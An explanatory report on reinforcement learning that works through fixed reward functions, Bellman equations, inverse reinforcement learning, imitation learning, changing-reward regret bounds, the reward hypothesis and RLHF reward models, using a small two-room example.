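# Fixed reward functions in reinforcement learning, and the alternatives of inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning

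## Reward, value and demonstrations: the basic terms and an example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, observes the results, and learns to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. The program may be playing chess, steering a robot arm or regulating the temperature of a vat of bacteria. Nobody tells it which action is correct, and the reward for a good action may arrive many steps later. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the field's two most important distinguishing features. Usually an engineer writes the rule for the reward before learning starts, and the rule stays fixed while the program learns.

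Two other approaches start from demonstrations, which are records of a person or machine (the demonstrator) performing the task. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In imitation learning, the learner acquires a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that reproduces the demonstrated behaviour, whether or not it also infers a reward. Both approaches use the terms of the Markov decision process (MDP), the mathematical model underlying reinforcement learning.

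### The parts of a Markov decision process

An MDP describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the learner is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a reward and arrives in the next state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, describes an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low, and its actions are to search, to wait, or (when the charge is low) to go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery sometimes leaves the charge low and sometimes drains the battery completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

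"Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's motors wore out with use, and worn motors drained the battery faster, the charge level alone would no longer be a sufficient state.

A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. The *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a single number to each state s and action a; some versions let the number depend on the next state too. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along a course of events:

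G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 up to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds only about 0.35 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

The *value function* of a policy gives the return that the learner can expect from each state if it follows that policy. The *Q-value* of a state and an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Without further qualification, V(s) and Q(s, a) below mean the optimal values, the largest that any policy can achieve. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman popularised in 1957:

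V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. The value of a state equals the immediate reward for the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The expression in square brackets is Q(s, a), so V(s) is the largest Q-value in the state. An agent that has the Q-values can therefore follow an optimal policy without knowing the dynamics, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

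Each state has one such equation, and when γ is below 1 the system has exactly one solution. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that connects economic and machine-learning work on inferring preferences, explains why. If we put two different guesses at V into the right-hand side, the gap between the results is at most γ times the gap between the guesses. Repeating this makes every starting guess converge to the same solution.

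### Two rooms and two buttons

A very small MDP illustrates all of this. A learner is in one of two rooms, A and B. Each room has two buttons, "stay" and "move". "Stay" always keeps the learner where it is, and "move" always takes it to the other room. Pressing "stay" in room B gives a reward of 1. Every other press gives 0, including the "move" that brings the learner into B. The discount factor is 0.9.

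In room B, a learner that stays forever receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. No policy can do better, because no single step gives a reward above 1, so V(B) = 10. In room A, pressing "move" gives no reward and puts the learner in B one step later, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting in A first multiplies that return by 0.9 for each step of delay. So V(A) = 9, and the four Q-values follow.

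| Room and button | Reward now | Next room | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| A, move | 0 | B | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | B | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| B, move | 0 | A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

The optimal policy is to press "move" in A and "stay" in B. Staying in A earns nothing immediately but still has a Q-value of 8.1, because the Q-value assumes that the learner acts optimally after that one press. One wrong press therefore lowers the value by 0.9 in A and by 1.9 in B. A learner that keeps choosing badly does far worse. If it tosses a fair coin at every step, its values are only 2.25 in A and 2.75 in B.

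A computer can reach the same numbers by starting from a guess and applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. From a guess of 0 for both rooms, the first round gives V(B) = 1 and V(A) = 0, the second gives 1.9 and 0.9, and the third gives 2.71 and 1.71. It takes 44 rounds to come within 0.1 of 10 and 9. The policy is already right after the first round, because from then on both guesses are too low by the same amount and only the difference between them affects the choice. Rawat and Rust note that, in general, adding a constant to V leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

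Larger problems take too long to solve exactly in this way, so practical methods approximate the solution. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of 2018.

### Reward, value and what the designer wanted

The reward, the value and the task designer's intention are different things, though people often confuse them. Pressing "move" in room A gives an immediate reward of 0, but its long-run value is 9 because of where it leads. Sutton and Barto liken reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how good a situation is. The environment supplies rewards directly, whereas the learner has to estimate values from experience and uses them to guide its choices. The distinction between reward and value disappears only when the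 discount factor is 0. Both buttons in A would then have a value of 0, and a learner in A would be as likely to stay as to leave.

The MDP has no symbol for the designer's intention. Suppose an engineer attached a reward to room B because a patient who needs company lies there. None of the four rewards refers to the patient, so if the nurses wheel the bed into room A, the optimal policy for the written reward still keeps the learner in B.

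Such gaps can arise even when the world does not change. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. Slow and quick escapes both have a return of 1, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner. A reward of −1 for every step before the exit would give quicker escapes a higher return. The chapter also warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them and lose the game.

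However, a reward that differs from the designer's goal can sometimes help. Sutton and Barto describe experiments in which a learner with limited time or information came closer to the designer's goal when it was rewarded for a somewhat different goal. They compare this with evolution, which gave animals a liking for certain tastes because animals cannot directly judge the nutritional value of most foods.

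### Three problems on the same example

In reinforcement learning the task supplies the reward and the learner looks for the policy. It usually does not know the dynamics, so it cannot just solve the Bellman equation. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

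The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose all four estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. The learner presses "stay" in B, receives a reward of 1, and raises its estimate for that action to 0.5. Later it presses "move" in A. It receives no reward but arrives in B, where the highest estimate is now 0.5, so the estimate for "move" in A rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The reward in B has now raised an estimate in A. The estimates converge to the true Q-values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, as Rawat and Rust recount. The learner must therefore keep pressing buttons that look inferior, at least occasionally.

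Now suppose an observer watches someone else in the two rooms, who presses "move" whenever in A and "stay" whenever in B. The observer cannot see the rewards. The task in IRL is to find a reward function that would account for this behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward of 1 for staying in B would fit, but so would a reward of 2, or a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell already treated having many possible answers as a key difficulty.

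The reward in this problem is usually still a fixed function, but the observer attributes it to the demonstrator and has to infer it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes it down. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) take the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor as known and a single fixed reward function as the unknown. Once the observer has settled on a reward, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can turn it into a policy.

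Imitation learning uses the same record of button presses to get a policy. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. For the two rooms, the resulting policy is "in A press move, in B press stay", and the learner infers nothing about what is rewarded. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) contrast imitation learning, which concerns how an expert solves a task, with IRL, which concerns why the expert behaves that way. They nevertheless count IRL as a branch of imitation learning, because an inferred reward can be used to reproduce the behaviour. Rawat and Rust use the term more narrowly, for copying that doesn't assume the actions were optimal, and contrast it with IRL. This report uses the broader definition.

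### Policies with a bonus for randomness

The optimal policy for the two rooms never presses the wrong button, but people sometimes do, and different people in the same situation choose differently. A deterministic policy cannot explain this variation. Such a policy also gives little information about the size of a reward, because raising the reward in B from 1 to 2 doubles every value but leaves the policy unchanged.

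Many IRL methods therefore assume an *entropy-regularised* policy. At every step the learner receives, besides the reward, a bonus for choosing at random. The bonus is the entropy of its policy in that state, H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), multiplied by a number λ called the temperature. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain. For two buttons it reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when both are equally likely. Cao and colleagues set out the consequence: the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), that is,

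π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

This is the softmax formula. It gives every action a nonzero probability, and better actions a higher one. Its Q-values include future bonuses as well as future rewards, so the table's values of 8.1 and 9 cannot be used in it directly. The learner has to solve a modified Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

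For the two rooms at temperature 1, the solution is about 10.9 for V(A) and 11.7 for V(B), both higher than before because they include the bonuses. The learner presses "move" in A about 67 per cent of the time and "stay" in B about 84 per cent of the time. At temperature 10 these figures fall to 51 and 54 per cent, close to a coin toss. At temperature 0.1 both exceed 99.9 per cent, and the policy is practically the deterministic one again. The size of the reward now affects behaviour too. If the reward for staying in B is 2 and the temperature remains 1, the figures rise to about 84 and 98 per cent. Halving the temperature instead would have the same effect, so an observer who does not know the temperature cannot tell whether the reward is larger or the temperature is lower.

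*Soft Q(λ)* (2026), a paper on learning algorithms for this setting, describes a penalty for departing from a default policy, which is more general than the entropy bonus. The penalty amounts to the entropy bonus when the default policy chooses all actions with equal probability.

Economists derived the softmax formula from a different explanation of why choices look random. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, a person always takes the best action but responds to temporary influences that the observer cannot see. If a demonstrator in room A presses "stay", for example, these models assume that it was the best action available, for a reason the observer missed. If each action's reward includes a random term from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) to represent these influences, the choices look random to the observer and follow exactly the softmax probabilities. Machine-learning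 researchers instead add a preference for mixed behaviour to the objective, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people have such a preference.

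## Why the reward is specified in advance and held constant

In the two rooms, pressing "stay" in B earns 1 every time. Most reinforcement learning also keeps the reward fixed. Mathewson (2024) observes in *The Reward Problem* that most research assumes a meaningful reward signal at every moment, usually because a person has programmed one. There are good reasons for fixing that signal in advance, though some are stronger than others.

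### The reward defines the task

Sutton and Barto divide the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which includes everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of its environment, and so are an animal's muscles. The calculation of the reward is also part of the environment, even if it happens inside the robot or animal. They place it there because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. If the learner in the two rooms could write its own rewards, it could award itself 1 for every press. Every policy would then have a value of 10, so the learner would have nothing to learn.

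What an agent knows does not determine the boundary between it and its environment. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still find the task hard, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

This argument rules out an agent that sets its own reward freely, but not an engineer who changes the reward every day, so holding the reward constant needs a further justification. The argument also leaves open the cases in which a learner can influence its reward indirectly, which a later section covers.

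### What a drifting reward does to the values

Part of the reason for holding the reward constant comes from the Bellman equation. As noted earlier, repeated sweeps through the equation bring all guesses at the values to one solution, and the proof uses the fixed reward. Suppose that two guesses, V and W, differ by at most D in any state. For a given state and action, the equation gives r + γ Σ P V for one guess and r + γ Σ P W for the other. The reward r is the same in both, so it cancels when we subtract, and the results differ by at most γD. The maximum over actions therefore also differs by at most γD.

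The cancellation works only if both expressions contain the same rewards and the same dynamics. If the reward changes between sweeps, each sweep moves the estimate towards a different solution. How far apart can two such solutions be? If no single reward changes by more than d, the return of any policy changes by at most

d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ)

and the best return can't change by more than this. With γ = 0.9 the limit is ten times d. The two rooms reach it: when the reward for staying in B goes from 1 to 1.1, V(B) goes from 10 to 11.

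Now let the reward drift by 0.01 after every sweep. Each sweep reduces the error to at most 0.9 of what it was, and then the change in reward moves the correct solution by up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. So

new error ≤ 0.9 × old error + 0.1

The right-hand side equals the old error when the error is 1. An error of that size can persist through any number of sweeps, even though the reward never changes by more than 0.01 at a time. In general, the lasting error can be as large as d/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for the same drift and γ = 0.99.

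This is a worst case for the values, and the policy may be affected much less. If the reward for staying in B rises by 0.01 per sweep, the estimate for B eventually lags by 1. But the estimate for A lags by 0.99, and since only the difference between the rooms affects the choice of button, the policy remains correct. Drift damages the policy when it affects the actions unequally, for instance when one reward rises while another falls.

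A single change to the reward is harmless if the reward then stays fixed long enough. An error of 1 shrinks below 0.1 within 22 sweeps. Animal trainers take advantage of this when they use shaping, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced. The trainer first rewards something the animal already does fairly often, then moves the reward in stages towards the desired behaviour. In effect, the learner faces a series of tasks, each with its own fixed reward. Sutton and Barto report that shaping works for computer learners too. Potential shaping is a different method, which adds terms to the reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

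A changing reward also makes it harder to learn from experience. Q-learning converges only if its step size shrinks, but a shrinking step size gives new rewards less and less influence on the estimates. A learner tracking a changing reward must keep its step size up, so its estimates keep fluctuating with every random outcome.

### A yardstick for comparing policies

A fixed reward also lets an engineer tell whether a learner has improved. In the two rooms, the coin-tossing policy has a value of 2.75 starting from B and the optimal policy has a value of 10. If someone measured the optimal policy, then raised the reward for staying in B from 1 to 5 before measuring the coin-tossing policy, the coin-tossing policy would score 13.75 and seem better. Similarly, if the average reward rises during a training run while the reward function is changing, the learner may have improved, or the same behavior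 may now earn more reward.

In practice, engineers change rewards, often many times. Sutton and Barto describe reward design as an informal trial-and-error search. When the agent fails to learn, or learns the wrong thing, the designer adjusts the reward and starts again. The designer can do this because they judge the results by another standard, which stays the same between attempts. So this reason supports having some fixed criterion, but that criterion need not be the learner's reward.

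### What can vary under a fixed reward function

Individual rewards can be random even when the reward function is fixed. In Sutton and Barto's general definition of an MDP, each state and action determine a joint probability distribution over the next state and the reward, and r(s, a) is the average of that reward. The can-collecting robot finds more cans on some searches than on others, even though the distribution stays fixed.

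The learner also doesn't need to know the reward function. Q-learning uses the individual rewards it receives, without access to the function that produced them.

A reward that depends on the time or on circumstances can still count as fixed if the state includes them. In the earlier example, the nurses moved the patient's bed from room B to room A, but the learner kept staying in B. If the state includes the bed's location as well as the learner's, there are four states instead of two, and one fixed rule gives a reward of 1 for pressing "stay" in the room with the bed and 0 otherwise. The state can also include an animal's hunger, so that food earns a larger reward when the animal is hungry.

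Enlarging the state has drawbacks. Adding the hour of the day multiplies the number of states by 24. Adding the full date means that no state ever occurs twice, so the learner can't improve by repetition unless it generalises from one date to another. The learner must also be able to observe whatever has been added, or infer it from past observations. Finally, the designer must foresee what to add, such as the position of the bed if the nurses might move it.

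### Rewards that change without warning

Suppose nobody can foresee the changes. Researchers usually study this case by letting an adversary choose a new reward function for every episode, an episode being one run of the task with a fixed number of steps. No learner can be optimal in every episode, because it doesn't know the rewards before it acts. The usual measure of success is therefore *regret*, the difference between what the learner collected and what the best single policy would have collected over the same episodes:

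regret = max over π of Σ Vₖ(π) − Σ Vₖ(πₖ)

Both sums run over the episodes k = 1, …, K. Vₖ(π) is the expected return of policy π under the rewards of episode k, and πₖ is the policy the learner used in that episode.

If the dynamics stay fixed, regret over K episodes need only grow as √K. The average regret per episode then shrinks as 1/√K, so running a hundred times as many episodes makes it ten times smaller. Even-Dar and colleagues introduced the problem with known dynamics in 2009, and Neu and colleagues later extended it to unknown dynamics.

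*Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2019) describes one method for a continuing task with known dynamics. When the dynamics are fixed, each policy visits each state-action pair with a definite long-run frequency that does not depend on the rewards. The policy's average reward is the sum of each pair's frequency multiplied by its reward. After every step, the algorithm looks for the frequencies that would have earned the most under all the rewards so far, with an entropy term added to keep the policy from changing sharply whenever the rewards change. Its regret after T steps is roughly proportional to √T and depends only logarithmically on the numbers of states and actions.

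The frequencies also explain why so much of the theory still applies when the reward function changes between episodes. A policy's total reward over all the episodes is its frequencies multiplied by the summed rewards, so the best single policy in hindsight is the optimal policy for the average of the reward functions. The standard of comparison is therefore still based on a fixed reward function, although the learner can calculate that function only afterwards.

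Researchers are still tightening the bounds. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, November 2026) assumes that the dynamics are fixed but unknown, and that the learner sees the entire reward function after each episode. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, its algorithm has a regret of about √(H³SAK), apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Earlier algorithms achieved HS√(AK) or √(H⁶SAK). No algorithm can do better than about H√(SAK), so the remaining gap is a factor of √H, or 10 for episodes of 100 steps. The core of the algorithm is a simple update after every episode, which multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential function of the action's estimated value plus a bonus, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

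A learner with low regret can still perform poorly. Suppose the reward is in room A for half of the episodes and in room B for the other half, in an unpredictable order. The best fixed policy collects about half of what a learner told the room in advance could collect, so a learner with no regret may miss about half of the available reward. Some researchers prefer to measure dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best *sequence* of policies. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) points out that bounds on dynamic regret depend on how often, or by how much, the environment changes.

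Changes in the dynamics are much harder to handle. If the adversary can choose new dynamics for every episode, a policy no longer has fixed frequencies. Averaging the dynamics does not help, because a policy's average behaviour under many different dynamics is generally not its behaviour under the average dynamics. Jin and colleagues cite two negative results. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that keeping regret below linear growth is computationally hard, even for a learner that receives full information after each episode. Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that a learner that sees only the rewards along its own path must have regret at least on the order of √(2ᴴK) or K, whichever is smaller. Jin and colleagues' algorithms guarantee regret of about √K plus a term measuring how far the dynamics depart from the best-fitting fixed dynamics. If they depart by a constant amount in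 every episode, that term grows in proportion to K, and the algorithms are no longer guaranteed to keep regret below linear growth.

*Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning is possible in principle in the fully adversarial case, where it had seemed impossible. The learner remembers the whole of the current episode, since the early steps may reveal which dynamics the adversary has chosen. In one of the paper's examples, the best policy that uses only the current state has an average loss of 2/5, while a policy with memory has none. The algorithm's regret grows as √((SA)ᴴK), where S and A now count the states and actions available at each step, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

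The exponent makes this kind of learning very slow. With two states, two actions and ten steps, the bound drops below the largest possible regret only after roughly 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With twenty steps, it takes almost three billion. For long tasks, then, the old conclusion that a learner can cope with arbitrarily changing rewards as long as the dynamics don't change more or less stands.

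### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

All of this assumes that a reward can express what we want. Richard Sutton named this assumption the *reward hypothesis*: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward received over time. Sutton and Barto defend it mainly with examples. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion, and for chess the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

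In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a preference between possible courses of events, or between gambles over them. They show that a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can reproduce that preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic axioms for rational choice under risk.

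| Axiom | Requirement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options compare as better, worse or equally good | Justice and mercy are simply not comparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Apple over banana, banana over chocolate, chocolate over apple |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same chance of a third outcome leaves their order unchanged | An apple is better than a banana, but a 50 per cent chance of a banana is better than a 50 per cent chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise |
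| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No gain in speed is worth any risk of injury, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | An apple is better than a banana, except just after eating an apple |

The first four axioms guarantee a utility for each complete course of events. One could define the reward for a step as the amount by which it changes that utility, but this reward might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom removes the dependence. It yields a reward function r and a discount factor γ, both depending only on the current step t, such that the utility of t followed by a future h is

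u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This has the same form as the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The preference determines r up to a positive scale factor. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

Anyone who writes down a reward function therefore implicitly accepts all five axioms. Some failures of the axioms are easy to repair. For example, a fixed reward can express the taste for variety in the last row if the observation records what the person last ate. But adding this kind of information would not make justice and mercy comparable.

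### Tasks that no reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from behaviour instead of outcomes. In its setup, a designer wants an agent to do a task and can communicate with it only through a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current step, as in an ordinary MDP. The designer may specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of courses of events. The paper proves that, for each of these three kinds of specification, some tasks have no suitable reward function.

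One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Suppose the agent passes through each state once, and the two actions earn a₁ and a₂ in the first state and b₁ and b₂ in the second. The acceptable policies earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁. The unacceptable ones, which repeat an action, earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. The two pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes the other two optimal as well.

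This is because an optimal policy chooses the best action in each state separately, while this task depends on the combination of choices. If Alice can change the second state to record which action Bob took in the first, she can reward a different one. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establishes that none exists.

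Bowling and colleagues, including Abel, criticise defining goals through behaviour. They argue that if the goal is already a list of good policies, intelligence has little left to do except carry one out. They would rather define goals by outcomes, before anything about the environment is settled, and leave the agent to work out which behaviour achieves them. The objection to the definition is fair, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the example. A designer who wants both policies and neither of the others still can't express that with this kind of reward.

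Other formal languages for goals also have limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several, including linear temporal logic, which states conditions such as "always avoid the stairs" or "eventually reach the door". It can express some orderings of policies that Markov rewards cannot. But in a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy either satisfies such a condition or fails it, so the logic can't rank three policies as good, better and best, while Markov rewards can.

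### One number for everything

The broadest criticism is of using a single number for reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that they think have limited the field. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that resist comparison. It is unclear, for example, how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, but the completeness axiom requires that one be ranked above the other or that the two be ranked equally.

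Some common attitudes to risk cannot be reproduced by maximising the expected sum of any reward. The economist Maurice Allais raised an example in 1953. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from both options. Anyone maximising expected reward must satisfy the independence axiom, which requires a person who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of one million as well.

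They concede that the hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since Sutton put it forward openly as a hypothesis and it led to many of the field's best-known results. They ask researchers to know which axioms they are accepting and to consider other ways of describing goals. Harutyunyan has since gone further. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) proposes rewards that are complex numbers, with the imaginary part representing a drive for coherence between the agent and its environment.

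In a journal-club discussion with David Abel, reported in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* (Hadi, 2026), Michael DeWeese argued that brains do have a common currency, roughly the chemical messenger dopamine, that covers things as different as beach walks and apples. When people appear to violate the axioms, the cause may be the shortcuts of a brain with limited capacity rather than a flaw in the idea of reward. This reply is plausible for the Allais puzzle, since some people change their answers once they see the inconsistency. It is weaker against incomparable values, because a brain that has to act will choose between a walk and an apple somehow, whether or not it has a common measure for them.

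### Where rewards come from

The axioms apply to preferences that already exist, and in the same discussion Abel treated the origin of those preferences as a separate question. Singh, Lewis and Barto studied that question in 2009 with a two-level computer model, and Sutton and Barto describe the results. On the lower level, a learner maximises a candidate reward over its lifetime. On the upper level, a search program tries many candidates and scores each by how well the learner does on a separate objective, which represents what the designer wants. The upper level represents evolution, and its objective represents reproductive fitness.

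The experiments showed that a learner with limited abilities may serve the designer better when its goal differs somewhat from the designer's. They also showed that success can depend on small details of the reward in unintuitive ways, and that the best details varied with the learner's limitations and its environment. Fitness would be a useless reward for an animal, because no animal can observe how many of its descendants will survive.

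In this model the reward is a tool, and the fixed standard is the objective on the upper level. Sorg, Lewis and Singh extended this idea in 2010 with a method that adjusts the reward while the learner is running, guided by an objective that does not change. Jonathan Sorg distinguished two uses of a reward, which are to define the task and to help the learner find a solution. The argument from definition applies only to the first use, so a reward that serves only to help the learner can change as often as is useful.

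### Goldberg's case for putting reward inside the agent

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objects to where the standard diagram draws the boundary between agent and environment. In the diagram, the environment gives the agent a reward together with the next state. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a blog post, sets out the argument against this, which Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii had made on social media. An animal receives no numerical reward from the world. Its brain receives electrical impulses from other nerve cells and has to infer from them what is going on outside. For example, the world contains photons of various wavelengths, and the brain constructs colour. They argue that an agent must likewise work out from changes in the world whether something good has happened, so the mechanism that produces the reward should be part of the agent.

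A common response is to add *intrinsic rewards*, which the agent generates for itself, for instance whenever an observation surprises it. The post argues that seeking surprise doesn't explain human curiosity. The night sky is among the most predictable sights, yet people have wondered about it for thousands of years. Similarly, if a stone gave off an endless, perfectly steady stream of blood, an agent that seeks surprise would lose interest within days, but a scientist might spend a lifetime studying it. People want explanations, and an event can be easy to predict but still unexplained. These examples are evidence against surprise as the only intrinsic reward, but the post allows that another might produce a desire to understand.

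Sutton and Barto already answer part of the objection in their definitions. They set the agent's boundary at the limit of its control, so they can accept that the reward arises inside the body. They compare it to a signal within an animal's brain, not to an object in the outside world, and they allow memories and even hallucinations to influence it. Much of the dispute is therefore about where to draw the agent's boundary in a diagram. An animal can't decide to enjoy a bitter taste, so Sutton and Barto place the circuit that produces the enjoyment outside the agent, while Goldberg would place it inside.

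The disagreement has practical consequences when the circuit can learn. Suppose the learner in the two rooms has a camera, and a program issues the reward when it recognises the patient in the picture. If the program never changes, the reward is a fixed function of the picture, and everything in this section applies, including the guarantee of a single solution. If the program is still learning to recognise patients, the same picture of the patient may receive a reward of 0 today and 1 tomorrow. The reward is then an estimate that can be wrong and that further evidence can correct. Reward models, which are networks trained to predict human judgements, produce rewards of this kind.

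## Reward as a prediction and reward as evidence

Researchers mean different things when they call reward a prediction. In temporal-difference learning, the learner predicts future rewards and takes the rewards themselves as given. A reward model predicts a person's judgement of the learner's behaviour, and the learner receives that prediction as its reward. In active inference, an agent's preferences are predictions that it acts to fulfil. Other researchers treat reward as evidence about an objective that the learner cannot observe.

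### Values as predictions of reward

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, estimates the value of each state under the policy the learner is following. After every step, the learner compares its old estimate with the reward it received plus its discounted estimate for the next state:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × error

Q-learning applies the same kind of correction to Q-values. Suppose the learner in the two rooms presses "move" in A and "stay" in B, starts with estimates of 0, and uses a step size α of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. The first "stay" in B gives an error of 1, so V(B) rises to 0.5. The second gives an error of 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.95, and V(B) rises to 0.975. Each further "stay" closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap between V(B) and 10. At 10 the error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, so learning stops.

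Learning changes only the predictions. The reward of 1 is the fixed target, and the learner has no way to tell if it is wrong. If the reward rose to 2 after the estimates had settled, the error would be 1 and the learner would raise its estimate. The claim that values predict reward is therefore compatible with a fixed reward function.

A good predictor of reward can partly function as a reward, which may be why people confuse the two. In the earlier Q-learning example, arriving in B raised the estimate for "move" in A even though it brought no reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes Singh, Lewis and Barto's comparison with animals, in which things that predict food or another primary reward come to act as rewards too. Brains may learn in a similar way. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine neurons encode the TD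 error. These neurons respond to an unexpected reward, but once a sound reliably precedes the reward, they respond to the sound instead. On this account, dopamine signals the error in a prediction of reward rather than the reward itself.

### Reward models as predictions of human judgement

Nobody can write down a rule that scores the helpfulness of an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people therefore compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and engineers train the reward model to predict their choices. The network gives each answer a score R. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

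P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that the person chooses either one is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the usual training rule, which minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the person's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other.

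The formula is the softmax rule for two options at temperature 1. A reward model therefore makes the same assumptions as much of inverse reinforcement learning, namely that the person has a fixed reward, chooses the better option more often than the worse one, and reveals the reward through those choices. Lambert notes that the RLHF literature rarely mentions this connection. He also questions the assumption that the reward is fixed, since people's preferences drift, even while they label a long series of examples.

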